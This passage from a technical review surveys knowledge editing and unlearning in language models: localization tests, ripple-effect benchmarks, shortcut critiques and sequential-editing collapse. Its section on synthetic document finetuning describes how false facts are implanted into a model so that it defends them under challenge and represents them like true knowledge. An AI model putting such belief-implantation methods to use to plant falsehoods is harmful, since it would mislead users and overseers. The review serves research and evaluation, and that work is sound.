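These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly measured success on the original prompt, because Guo and colleagues also found little difference between regions on that measure. The fact-lookup layers for sports are the same early layers for every athlete, so these results don't show that researchers need to locate each fact separately.

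### The relearning test

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the edits had removed the original facts or only hidden them. They retrained the model on the correct sports for half of the athletes whose facts had been edited, then asked it about the other half. Since one athlete's sport doesn't determine another's, the retraining shouldn't teach the model those answers. If the model recovers them anyway, it probably still had the information.

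The retraining used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of a model's original weights. The matrices had rank 512, and training lasted 20 iterations. The model recovered as much as 63 percent of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20 percent after fact-lookup edits.

This contrast overstates the case for localization. The paper's appendix reports that edits to the whole model, to all MLP layers and to random regions were competitive with the fact-lookup edits on this test. The test is good evidence that causal tracing leads to fragile edits, but weaker evidence that finding the fact-lookup layers is better than not localizing at all.

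The test was also uninformative on other tasks. After the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, all the edited models fully relearned the original sport, because a model could infer from half the players that the rest also play basketball. On CounterFact, no edited model recovered more than 7 percent.

Probes gave some further support. After edits based on causal tracing, probes could still identify an athlete's original sport from the early layers almost perfectly, but they were much less successful after fact-lookup edits. In Gemma-2-9B, however, editing the whole model did about as well as fact-lookup edits on this measure.

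### Choosing a location for each fact

Some researchers think localization has helped editing less than hoped because methods such as MEMIT use the same layers for every fact. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Efficient Editing for Large Language Models*, propose choosing the important neurons for the particular knowledge being edited. They report better performance than existing methods, but their method also groups similar facts and updates them in a single step, so we can't tell from the overall improvement how much the choice of neurons contributed. *TULIP* (2026) applies a similar idea to unlearning, choosing layers for each input.

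A different approach is to ask where an update would do the most good, regardless of where the knowledge is. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, give each small group of weights, g, an Intervention Score:

Score(g) = (F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

F is the forgetting they expect if the planned update changes only that group. R and P are the expected damage to knowledge and behaviour that the model should keep, and N measures nonspecific changes to the model. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The researchers estimate these effects by combining the direction of the planned update with the gradient of each outcome.

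For example, suppose one group has F = 0.8 and R = 0.6, and another has F = 0.5 and R = 0.2. If P is zero and N is 0.1 for both, their scores are about 2 and 3. The second group is the better choice, even though changing the first would produce more forgetting.

The best place to intervene also depends on the training objective. Qian and colleagues chose equally large sets of groups of weights for two similar unlearning objectives, and each set shared only about a quarter of its groups with the other (an overlap of about 0.143, measured as the shared groups divided by all the groups in either set). If storage alone determined where to intervene, the sets should have been much more alike.

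The full method, which can also revise its choice during training, had a higher average than the alternatives in 19 of 20 comparisons on one dataset, but several of the differences were close to zero. With a third objective, some simpler methods still scored higher.

### When researchers know the true location

In most localization experiments, nobody knows where the model really stores the fact. If an edit fails, the localization method might have found the wrong place, or knowing the right place might not help with editing. Researchers can tell these possibilities apart by putting the knowledge in a known place themselves.

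In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found through controlled experiments that confining unlearning to the region known to hold the knowledge does not always help. They conclude that researchers shouldn't assume that changing the parameters in that region will remove the knowledge effectively.

Qian and colleagues got a similar result by inserting synthetic facts through known sets of trainable parameters. Their localization score identified the correct set very accurately (0.981, where chance is 0.5). Yet intervening where a fact was stored worked better for only 17 of 36 targets, which is about chance. LoRA gave the better result for 35 of the 36. It may have been the more effective tool in this experiment, so the result is weaker evidence about choosing between two otherwise similar regions.

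In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on invented people's personal details, half to be unlearned later and half to be kept. They divided the people into six groups, and during training they let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible weights. They then checked whether unlearning methods changed the right weights by measuring the probability that a weight from the true region shows more sign of unlearning than one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

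For email addresses in the smaller model, the most precise existing method was SimNPO, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers. It scored only 0.515. An "oracle" method, which used the known location of the details to change only the weights there, scored 0.915. SimNPO still made the model forget the addresses nearly as well as the oracle did.

The oracle's advantage was clearer when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the email addresses. They trained the models to answer questions about other people, then asked up to 200 questions about each person the models were supposed to have forgotten. The oracle models leaked the fewest addresses. But for phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did.

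This suggests that precise localization can make unlearning more robust, but the oracle and SimNPO differed in training objective as well as location. Ordinary training also doesn't confine each person's details to a fixed set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in ordinary dense models may not be very localized.

Where knowledge is stored may also matter less than what else depends on the same part of the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) treats this dependence as a separate question and links the side effects of unlearning to the structure that unwanted knowledge shares with knowledge the model should keep.

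### What a fair test needs

To find out whether knowing the location helps with editing, researchers should compare different candidate regions while keeping everything else the same. Qian and colleagues specify the same training objective, optimizer, sequence of training examples, number of editable parameters and final evaluation for each region. They judge each result by how much of the target knowledge the model forgets, minus the damage to everything else.

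Researchers also need to tune the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, with equal care for every region. When Guo and colleagues edited 64 athletes in Gemma-7B, the best learning rate for the fact-lookup layers was five times the best rate for the whole model. They tuned the rate separately for the fact-lookup layers, the whole model and the causal-tracing region, but reused the causal-tracing settings for the random region. That might be why the random region did so badly in the basketball test, where the model still answered 95.2 percent of the original prompts correctly.

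A method that picks a layer for each fact should have to beat a fixed early-to-middle layer as well as a random region, since the fixed layer outperformed causal tracing. Editing the whole model is another useful comparison because it needs no localization, although it changes more parameters. The tests should include new question formats and relearning, which revealed differences that the original prompts did not.

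Researchers could use the LACUNA models to test the effect of location directly. They could run the oracle's training objective in the true region and then, starting again from the same model, in a random region of equal size. If the model trained in the true region still leaked fewer details after both runs were tuned equally carefully, the region's location would be the most likely reason.

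## Whether the model draws the consequences of an edit

A model edited to name a company's new chief executive may answer correctly when asked directly. In a progress report on knowledge editing, Yao, Chen and colleagues write that the same model often gives the old name or a confused answer when the question is part of a story or takes several steps to answer.

Suppose that a company called Acme, which makes the Zephyr phone, replaces its chief executive, Ana, with Ben. The edit changes one triple, but several other answers should change with it, and many should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call the changes that follow from an edit its ripple effects. They define six tests, which would look like this for Acme:

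| Test | Question after the edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which company does Ben run? | Acme |
| Compositionality I (the edited fact comes first) | Where was Acme's chief executive born? | Ben's birthplace |
| Compositionality II (the edited fact comes second) | Who runs the company that makes the Zephyr phone? | Ben |
| Subject aliasing | Who is the chief executive of Acme Corporation? | Ben |
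| Relation specificity | Where is Acme's head office? | The same as before |
| Preservation (for an edit that adds a board member) | Who else is on Acme's board? | The existing members |

### RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues turned these tests into RippleEdits, a benchmark of 4,000 edits: 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects, and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. They wrote rules by hand for 54 relations. For example, if an edit changes a person's mother, the person's siblings usually change too. Applying the rules to Wikidata, a public database of facts, produced an average of between 19 and 27 test questions per edit.

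They scored only edits that had worked on the original prompt, and only questions that the model could answer correctly beforehand. A low score therefore can't be due to a failed edit or to missing background knowledge. The average scores for ROME, MEMIT and MEND were still only 38 to 66 percent, depending on the model and the set of edits. These are the results for GPT-2 XL:

| Test | ROME (%) | MEMIT (%) | MEND (%) |
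|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row, perhaps the most worrying, covers questions about facts that the edit should not affect. The model answered all of them correctly before an edit with ROME and got more than 60 percent wrong afterward. CounterFact's test for side effects would miss this damage because it includes only questions about other subjects.

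According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), the results show that models do worst on two-step questions, while *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical generalization the hardest category. In GPT-2 XL, MEND did worst on two-step questions, and ROME and MEMIT did worst on logical generalization. Every method scored at least 86.8 percent on alternative names.

Popular subjects were harder to edit consistently. ROME scored 53.8 percent on logical generalization in GPT-J for random subjects but 5.5 percent for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because more facts depend on an edit to a popular subject.

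When an edited model failed, it gave the old answer only in a minority of cases. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures after ROME edits to LLaMA. The model gave the original answer in 20.5 percent of them and declined to answer in 45 percent, for instance by calling the matter a mystery. In the rest, it gave a wrong or unrelated answer.

Stating the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", outperformed ROME by more than 10 percentage points in GPT-NeoX and 29 in LLaMA.

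The direction of the weight changes may explain why some consequences follow from an edit and others don't. *ChainEdit* cites work by Qin and others that compares the gradient for an edited fact with the gradients for related facts. If two gradients point in similar directions, a small step that makes one fact more likely will also make the other more likely. But two facts can be logically connected without having similar gradients, so an edit could easily change one and leave the other unchanged.

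### Longer chains of facts

RippleEdits covers at most two steps, while *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests chains of two to four facts. In one chain, Andrew Stanton created the film *WALL-E*, his employer is Pixar, and Pixar's headquarters are in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the film's creator and move the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked which city the employer of the film's creator is headquartered in, the edited model should answer Beijing instead of Emeryville.

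The researchers used only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. ChatGPT wrote three versions of each question, and a model passed if it answered any of them correctly. The table shows GPT-J's results when the researchers made only the edits relevant to one question at a time.

| Method | Edited facts recalled (%) | Chains with every fact recalled (%) | Full question correct (%) | Full question correct, step by step (%) |
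|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The unedited model could recall every fact it needed but answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, so editing does not explain all of the failures. After ROME or MEMIT edits, the model could recall nearly all the individual facts but answered only about 7 percent of the full questions correctly. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the methods hard-code new facts instead of integrating them.

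The last column gives the scores when the model wrote out its reasoning. This helped ROME most, probably because the new fact then appears in the text and later steps can draw on it. With real changes, such as a new British prime minister, MEND's score rose from 16.0 to 38.2 percent with written reasoning.

Zhong and colleagues also propose an alternative called MeLLo, which keeps the edits in a list outside the model. The model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each, and checks its answer against the most relevant edit on the list. With GPT-J, MeLLo answered 38.9 percent of the questions correctly when the list held the edits for one question. This fell to 14.2 percent when it held the edits for 3,000 questions, compared with 5.4 percent for MEMIT. (Zhong and colleagues corrected this set of 3,000 questions in September 2024 because some edits conflicted, so earlier and later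 results may not be comparable.)

### Rules from a knowledge graph

Writing rules by hand limits how many topics a benchmark can cover. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automate this step. They collect facts related to each edit from a public database and use the program AMIE3 to find rules in them. A language model then writes questions based on these rules.

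An evaluation of older editing methods on GPT-2 models measured how many words the model's answer shared with the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 100. On the MLaKE dataset, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on facts that should follow from them. The same model edited with ROME scored 10.2 and 6.1. In GPT-2 XL, a method based on knowledge neurons scored lower on the edited facts (1.3) than on those that should follow from them (14.3).

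These results are hard to interpret. The scores on the edited facts are so low that many edits probably failed, and a model can't draw consequences from a fact it hasn't learned. Some of the generated questions are also barely related to any edit. One sample question is about the astronomer Carl Sagan's occupation, and the expected answer is "author". A method that barely changed the model could do well on such questions, which might explain the result for knowledge neurons.

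The rules themselves can be doubtful. One edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia. The benchmark expects her husband's citizenship to change too, because spouses typically share one. But spouses can have different citizenships, so a model that left his unchanged might well be right.

### Why an edit can miss the second step

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these failures to where and when a model looks up each fact. In one of the paper's examples, "The capital of the country that Eddie Mathews was a citizen of is", the model first has to identify Mathews's country, the United States, and then its capital.

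Yao and colleagues looked for this intermediate answer in Llama 3 8B. On questions that the model answered correctly, the intermediate answer first became detectable around layer 6, at the end of the phrase describing the country. It appeared at the last token of the prompt around layer 13, and the final answer appeared there around layer 19. The model therefore looks up the second fact later than the first, and at a different token.

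ROME and MEMIT change early MLP layers, and their edits take effect when an edited layer receives the subject's key. Suppose someone uses ROME to give the United States a new capital. The question about Mathews doesn't mention the United States, and the model works out the country only after the edited layer has processed the prompt, so the new capital never enters the computation. Similarly, an edit to "Acme" might have no effect on a question about the maker of the Zephyr phone.

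WISE changes later layers, so it has the reverse problem. If the edited fact comes first in the chain, the model may use the old fact before computation reaches the edited layer. Yao and colleagues report that ROME did worse when the edited fact came second, and WISE did worse when that fact came first.

This can't be the whole explanation, because in RippleEdits, ROME did about equally well in GPT-2 XL whether the edited fact came first or second (37.9 and 37.7 percent), although the two sets of questions were not matched for difficulty. Even when the model uses the edited fact, the next step can fail. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model produce the word "Ben", but the search doesn't ensure that later layers can use this vector to look up Ben's birthplace.

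Yao and colleagues found some evidence of this when they edited a model to change Mathews's citizenship to the United Kingdom. The signal for the new country was weaker at the last token after edits with AlphaEdit or MEMIT than after an edit with their own method. When asked for the capital of Mathews's country, the model edited with MEMIT answered "Moscow", and the one edited with AlphaEdit answered "Birmingham".

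### Circuit-aware editing

Yao and colleagues designed CaKE (Circuit-aware Knowledge Editing) to make new facts available at both stages. They train the model on plain statements of the fact and on short puzzles that require it. If the edit makes someone a Japanese citizen, the training data might include these two puzzles:

- Three people wear red, blue and green clothes, and the new citizen is the one in green. What is the country of citizenship of the person in green? The model has to identify the person before it can use the new fact.
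- A book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72. On which page does this person's country appear? The model has to recall the new fact and then use it in another step.

The colours and page numbers are arbitrary, so the puzzles don't give away answers to the test questions. This table shows results for Llama 3 8B on a set of false facts from MQuAKE and on its set of real changes:

| Method | Single steps, false facts (%) | Full question, false facts (%) | Full question, real changes (%) |
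|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 86.8 | 17.6 | 8.4 |
| MEMIT | 76.3 | 11.5 | 3.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| LoRA on the facts alone | 66.0 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
| CaKE | 90.6 | 57.3 | 81.4 |

CaKE also improved results on four-step questions, although its puzzles have only two steps. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than one point.

These gains are large, but CaKE uses LoRA to train every layer rather than making a localized edit, and the analysis of the mechanism influences only the choice of training data. To show that the analysis helped, researchers would have to compare CaKE with training on equally varied puzzles written without the analysis. The puzzles made less difference in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, where LoRA on the facts alone reached 53.2 percent on the false facts and CaKE reached 65.4 percent.

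### Edits as shortcuts

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that locate-then-edit methods may not insert facts at all. These methods look for a small change that makes the model produce a particular word, much as attacks on image classifiers look for a tiny change to a picture that makes the classifier give the wrong label. Such attacks succeed without changing what the picture shows, and Liu and colleagues suspect that edits may also exploit meaningless shortcuts.

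To test whether a model draws the consequences of an edit, the researchers added the word "not" to the prompt. One edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model should complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it shouldn't give that answer after "is not". The researchers also tried the reverse, editing the model with the statement that her mother tongue is not English and then asking what it is.

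They applied nine methods to two models, with 2,000 edits from each of four datasets. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B gave the target answer after MEMIT edits. High scores are good in the first column and bad in the other two.

| Dataset | Edited with "is", asked "is" (%) | Edited with "is", asked "is not" (%) | Edited with "is not", asked "is" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 81.5 |
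| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 43.6 |

The results for the first three datasets are expected, given how the methods work. The edit acts on the vector for "Darrieux", which can't reflect later words, so the edited layer produces the same output there whether "is" or "is not" follows. Later layers would have to distinguish the two, and the edit doesn't train them to.

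Liu and colleagues overstate their results when they say that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On WikiCounterFact, no method gave the target answer after "is not" more than 8.2 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B. Some of the failures elsewhere might come from a general weakness with negation. An unedited model could well complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", and comparing edited facts with ordinary ones would show how much of the failure is due to the edit. Damage from making 2,000 edits to one model may also have contributed.

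A second test avoids negation. The researchers asked edited models whether the new fact was true or false, and the correct answer was always "true". After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5 7B with CounterFact, the model produced the new answer 93.4 percent of the time but answered "true" only 37.3 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. This is probably better evidence for the shortcut argument, because it shows that an edit can make a model produce an answer that it labels false in another format.

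### Training on synthetic documents

If edits are shallow because they only teach a model to complete one sentence, training on many kinds of text might work better. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compares AlphaEdit with prompting and with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true.

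They wanted to know how deeply a model "believes" an implanted fact, by which they mean how closely it behaves like a fact learned in ordinary training. They measure this in three ways:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in related tasks. After learning that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, it might have to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
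- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact under pressure. The researchers told it that its training had included something false, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.
- The third measure is whether the model's internal states resemble those for true statements, which the researchers tested with probes and sparse autoencoders.

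Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as an invented decision by a golfer, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse-cube law. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents based on this description, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document helped stop the model from mentioning the fact in unrelated conversations.

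AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. Prompting worked well on related tasks, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. After training on synthetic documents, the model usually used the fact in related tasks and defended it in debate, and its internal states often resembled those for true statements.

Models learned the absurd facts less robustly. A model trained on the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Probes could also distinguish such facts from genuine knowledge.

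The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. Its developers designed it for single triples, so Slocum and colleagues had to break each description into separate one-sentence edits, while the other method trained the model on 40,000 documents. But the amount of text may not be the main reason for the difference. When the researchers trained models on paraphrases of the description instead, the fact generalized less well, and they conclude that the variety of the documents matters a great deal. The most successful method in this study does not use information about where the model stores the fact.

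To save compute, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trains one model on synthetic documents with the relevant false fact in its instructions, rather than training a separate model on each fact. This worked better than putting the fact in an ordinary model's prompt, but the model gave up the fact more easily in long arguments than the separately trained models did.

### What should change with a belief

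All these tests depend on someone knowing what follows from an edit. This is clear enough for some questions about Acme. But suppose Ben used to run another company, Birch. The edit doesn't determine who runs Birch now or, if Acme is in a different city, whether Ben has moved there.

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that this difficulty is common and that better methods alone can't solve it. Philosophers have studied belief revision for decades without agreeing on which old beliefs a rational person should give up when new information contradicts them. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Researchers must decide which of these is most likely before they can grade the model's answer about Obama's nationality.

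This is one of 12 problems that Hase and colleagues describe. Another is that an edit usually comes without a source or any context, although a model should perhaps accept a correction from its developer and resist a false claim from a user. It is also unclear whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise or imitates the many people who wrote its training data, who disagree with one another. An edited model might be inconsistent because of the editing method or because it was already inconsistent before the edit.

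To get a test with definite answers, Hase and colleagues created an artificial world and trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about it. In this world, some facts make others more likely. For example, a person's occupation depends on where they studied. The right probability for an occupation then comes from Bayesian statistics:

P(occupation) = sum over all schools of P(occupation | school) × P(school)

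Suppose there are only two schools, and 80 percent of people from school A and 10 percent from school B are architects. If Arthur has a 95 percent chance of having attended A, the probability that he is an architect is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.765. After an edit that makes B 95 percent likely, that probability should fall to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135.

The researchers edited the model with a small LoRA update to its MLP layers. The edited model gave the new answer to every edited prompt, and its answers about other subjects hardly changed. But when an edit should also have changed a second fact about the same person, the model's answer matched the Bayesian answer only 1 percent of the time, down from 97 percent before the edits.

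The model was much smaller than those in ordinary use, and even before the edits it had not learned what words such as "not" mean. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

The Bayesian model that Hase and colleagues use as their standard is also debatable. In one case, the edit changes where Grace Stone Coates studied. Under the Bayesian model, she is then probably a politician and not a Hollywood producer. That model estimates her occupation only from her place of study, so it gives no separate weight to the sentences that describe her as a producer. A person who had read those sentences would probably still think she was a producer who had studied somewhere else. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could choose other Bayesian models, and some of these might agree more often with the edited model.

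One practical response to the wider problem is for whoever makes an edit to specify its consequences too. Slocum and colleagues do this in their descriptions of invented worlds, which can state, for example, whether a new law of gravity changes the length of the year. This makes it clearer which test answers are correct, but nobody could list every consequence of such a large change.

Real updates are easier because researchers can check what happened. Hase and colleagues suggest testing models on events that happened after their training data ends. They point out that almost all tests replace true answers with false ones, even though earlier work found that inserting a falsehood is easier than correcting a mistake. For Acme, a developer could find out whether Birch has appointed a successor to Ben and, if so, make that a second edit.

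## What repeated editing does to the rest of the model

Updating the model with Acme's new chief executive took one edit, and Birch's would take another. A developer who kept a model up to date this way would soon make thousands of edits to it, one after another, which researchers call sequential editing. They want to know whether the early edits still work after the later ones, and whether the model can still do everything else. The answers depend a good deal on how they score the model.

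### Scoring by free generation

Many published scores come from teacher forcing, in which the tester supplies the correct answer one token at a time. Suppose an edit moves Acme's head office to New York City, and each of the three words is one token. The tester checks whether the model predicts "New", then adds "New" to the prompt, whatever the model predicted, and checks the next word. After "New", "York" is an easy guess, and so is "City" after "New York". A model that would have answered "London" can therefore get two of the three tokens right and score 67 percent.

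Teacher forcing supplies the correct earlier tokens when testing a model, but in ordinary use the model continues from its own output, so one wrong token often makes the rest of the answer wrong. If a model gets each token right 80 percent of the time when the earlier ones are correct, it will produce a correct three-token answer about 51 percent of the time (0.8³). Teacher forcing also stops at the end of the correct answer, so it can't detect a model that writes "New York City" and then retracts it.

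*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tests editing methods on QAEdit, a benchmark based on widely used question-answering datasets, and has the edited model write its own answers without teacher forcing. The methods succeeded on 38.5 percent of single edits, compared with 96.8 percent in earlier reports. The new benchmark accounts for some of that gap, but every method also did worse when removing teacher forcing was the only change, and the weakest methods lost the most.

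Free generation creates a different problem, because someone has to decide whether each answer is right. A common shortcut is to search the text for the expected words, but if those words are "New York City", the search would also accept "Acme's head office is not in New York City". *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) checked answers manually and found that such matching tends to accept wrong ones. It also found that the choice of measure, or the number of edits made at a time, can change how editing methods rank.

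### Collapse under sequential editing

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues tested freely generated answers after long series of edits. They used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to judge whether each answer meant the same as the expected one, and its judgments matched people's on 96 percent of 250 sampled answers. The table shows the percentage of edited ZsRE facts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got right as the number of edits grew.

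| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 84 | 80 | 74 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 73 | 71 | 0 |
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

ROME fails within 50 edits. MEMIT holds up for at least 500 and has failed completely by 1,000. Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 facts with MEMIT, but all at once, in a different model and with a more lenient test. When MEMIT makes its edits one after another, its formula has no term to protect the earlier ones. AlphaEdit's formula has one, which might help explain why it lasts longer.

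After a single edit, WISE already scored about the same as the unedited model. The edits hardly worked, so its row probably doesn't show a collapse. WISE did better in Llama-2-13B, scoring 31 percent after single edits, and its settings for Llama-3.1 may have been wrong.

After the researchers had applied every edit in the dataset, the scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were:

| Method | Reliability (%) | Generality (%) | Locality (%) | Portability (%) |
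|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME or MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| SCR (retrieval) | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

The locality column reports how often the model answered unrelated questions correctly, although Ren and colleagues define locality in the usual way, as agreement with the unedited model. The unedited model gets only 14.3 percent of these questions right, so a method that changed nothing would also score 14.3. After editing with AlphaEdit, the model scores 8.4, about two-fifths lower.

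A separate check measured how often answers to unrelated questions matched the unedited model's word for word. After sequential editing, the match rate was 1.3 percent with AlphaEdit, 46 percent with SCR, which adds stored facts to the prompt, and 100 percent with GRACE. Retrieval therefore changes many unrelated answers too, although accuracy did not fall and some changes may only affect the wording.

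AlphaEdit's performance also depends heavily on the model and the settings. In Llama 2 and Mistral, its scores after sequential editing were close to zero. Ren and colleagues tried only two strengths for its penalty on large changes. In Llama 3.1 with the weaker penalty, AlphaEdit got 86.6 percent of single edits right but only 37.2 percent after the full series. With the stronger penalty, it got 65.0 percent of single edits right and 66.7 percent after the full series. A developer who tuned the method on single edits would therefore choose the weaker penalty, which does worse after the full series. A search over more values might find better settings.

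### Why small changes might add up

Ren and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a model's internal states vary. Suppose researchers run a model on n inputs, collect the vectors that one layer produces, and subtract their average. The vectors vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds these directions and gives each a singular value, σₖ. The vectors' typical size along direction k is σₖ/√n. If an edit moves a vector by cₖ in that direction, the change relative to the typical size is:

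Rₖ = √n |cₖ| / σₖ

The researchers used 100,000 inputs. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is 4,922 and the smallest is 0.0000385. Dividing a singular value by the square root of the number of inputs, about 316, gives the typical size in that direction. In the strongest direction the typical size is about 15.6, so a change of 0.01 is less than a thousandth of it. In the weakest direction, the same change is about 82,000 times the typical size.

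In the worst case, every edit pushes the model the same way, so the changes add up and Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits. Edits that push in different directions would partly cancel out. The strongest directions at a layer can also shift. A comparison of the top ten at layer 30 before and after editing used a scale where 1 means a close match. ROME scored 0.97 after ten edits and 0.27 after 20, whereas AlphaEdit still scored 0.97 after 1,000.

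Ren and colleagues checked whether edited models with a larger Rₖ had lower performance scores. They used rank correlation, in which −1 means one measure always falls as the other rises.

| Method | Correlation with reliability | With locality | With portability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | −0.86 | −0.91 | −0.86 |
| MEMIT | −0.96 | −0.73 | −0.81 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.20 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

The correlations for ROME and MEMIT are strong, but they don't show that the disturbance causes the damage. Disturbance and damage both increase with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if something else caused the damage. None of the correlations for AlphaEdit is statistically significant. The researchers suggest that AlphaEdit limits interference by restricting its edits to spare directions, but this doesn't explain its losses in locality.

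The measurements raise further doubts. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit, Rₖ was above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions at layer 30, yet models still work after one edit. A large relative change may be harmless if later layers make little use of that direction. Ren and colleagues say they do not assume that the weak directions are meaningful. The average disturbance at this layer was 9.00 for all three methods, with the same spread and maximum. Three different methods are unlikely to disturb a layer by exactly the same amount, so some of the measured disturbance may not come from the edits.

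The researchers describe their theory as a falsifiable hypothesis that depends on several assumptions, including that the model's main directions stay fairly stable over a short series of edits. They also say their results don't justify rejecting parameter editing altogether, since it may work under carefully controlled conditions or with better safeguards.

### Models that reason before answering

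Some models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which gives them many opportunities to depart from an edit. Ren and colleagues tested one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. After sequential editing on ZsRE, AlphaEdit averaged 24.16 across the four measures and SCR averaged 60.19. Both averages look low partly because the locality score again counts correct answers. The unedited model scores only 15.50 on locality, so a method that preserved every answer would also score 15.50. The reliability scores are easier to interpret, at 46 percent for AlphaEdit and 90 percent for SCR.

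In one transcript of a failed edit, the model had been edited to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth. The model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then rejected the name and settled on Clovis I, a Frankish king. This was neither the new answer nor the old one, Oedipus, who is Eteocles's father in the myth. The researchers present the case as outdated knowledge overriding the edit, but the model seems to have followed associations with the name Dagobert, which belonged to several Frankish kings.

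Another case is closer to a true reversion. An edit placed the star Tau Herculis in a constellation called Hornax. The model started from "Hornax", but treated that as the star's name and gave the constellation as Hercules, which is correct. In a third case, an edit about Kanye West's child led the model to discuss a film character instead. A test that checked only the first few words would have counted at least the first two edits as successes.

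The damage to reasoning itself depended on the method. Before editing, the model averaged 53.5 percent on five sets of mathematics problems. After 100 edits, it averaged 0 percent with ROME and 53.1 percent with AlphaEdit. At least over 100 edits, the AlphaEdit result doesn't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that parameter editing consistently damages a model's core abilities.

### Retrieval compared with parameter editing

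SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) keeps new facts as ordinary text. When a question arrives, it searches for relevant facts, filters them and puts them in the prompt. SCR scored 46.4 percent on portability, compared with 8.6 percent for AlphaEdit. Several members of the team that ran this comparison had also developed SCR, so an independent test would be useful, but the lead is large. The result fits the earlier finding that models reason more easily with facts in a prompt than with facts inserted into their weights.

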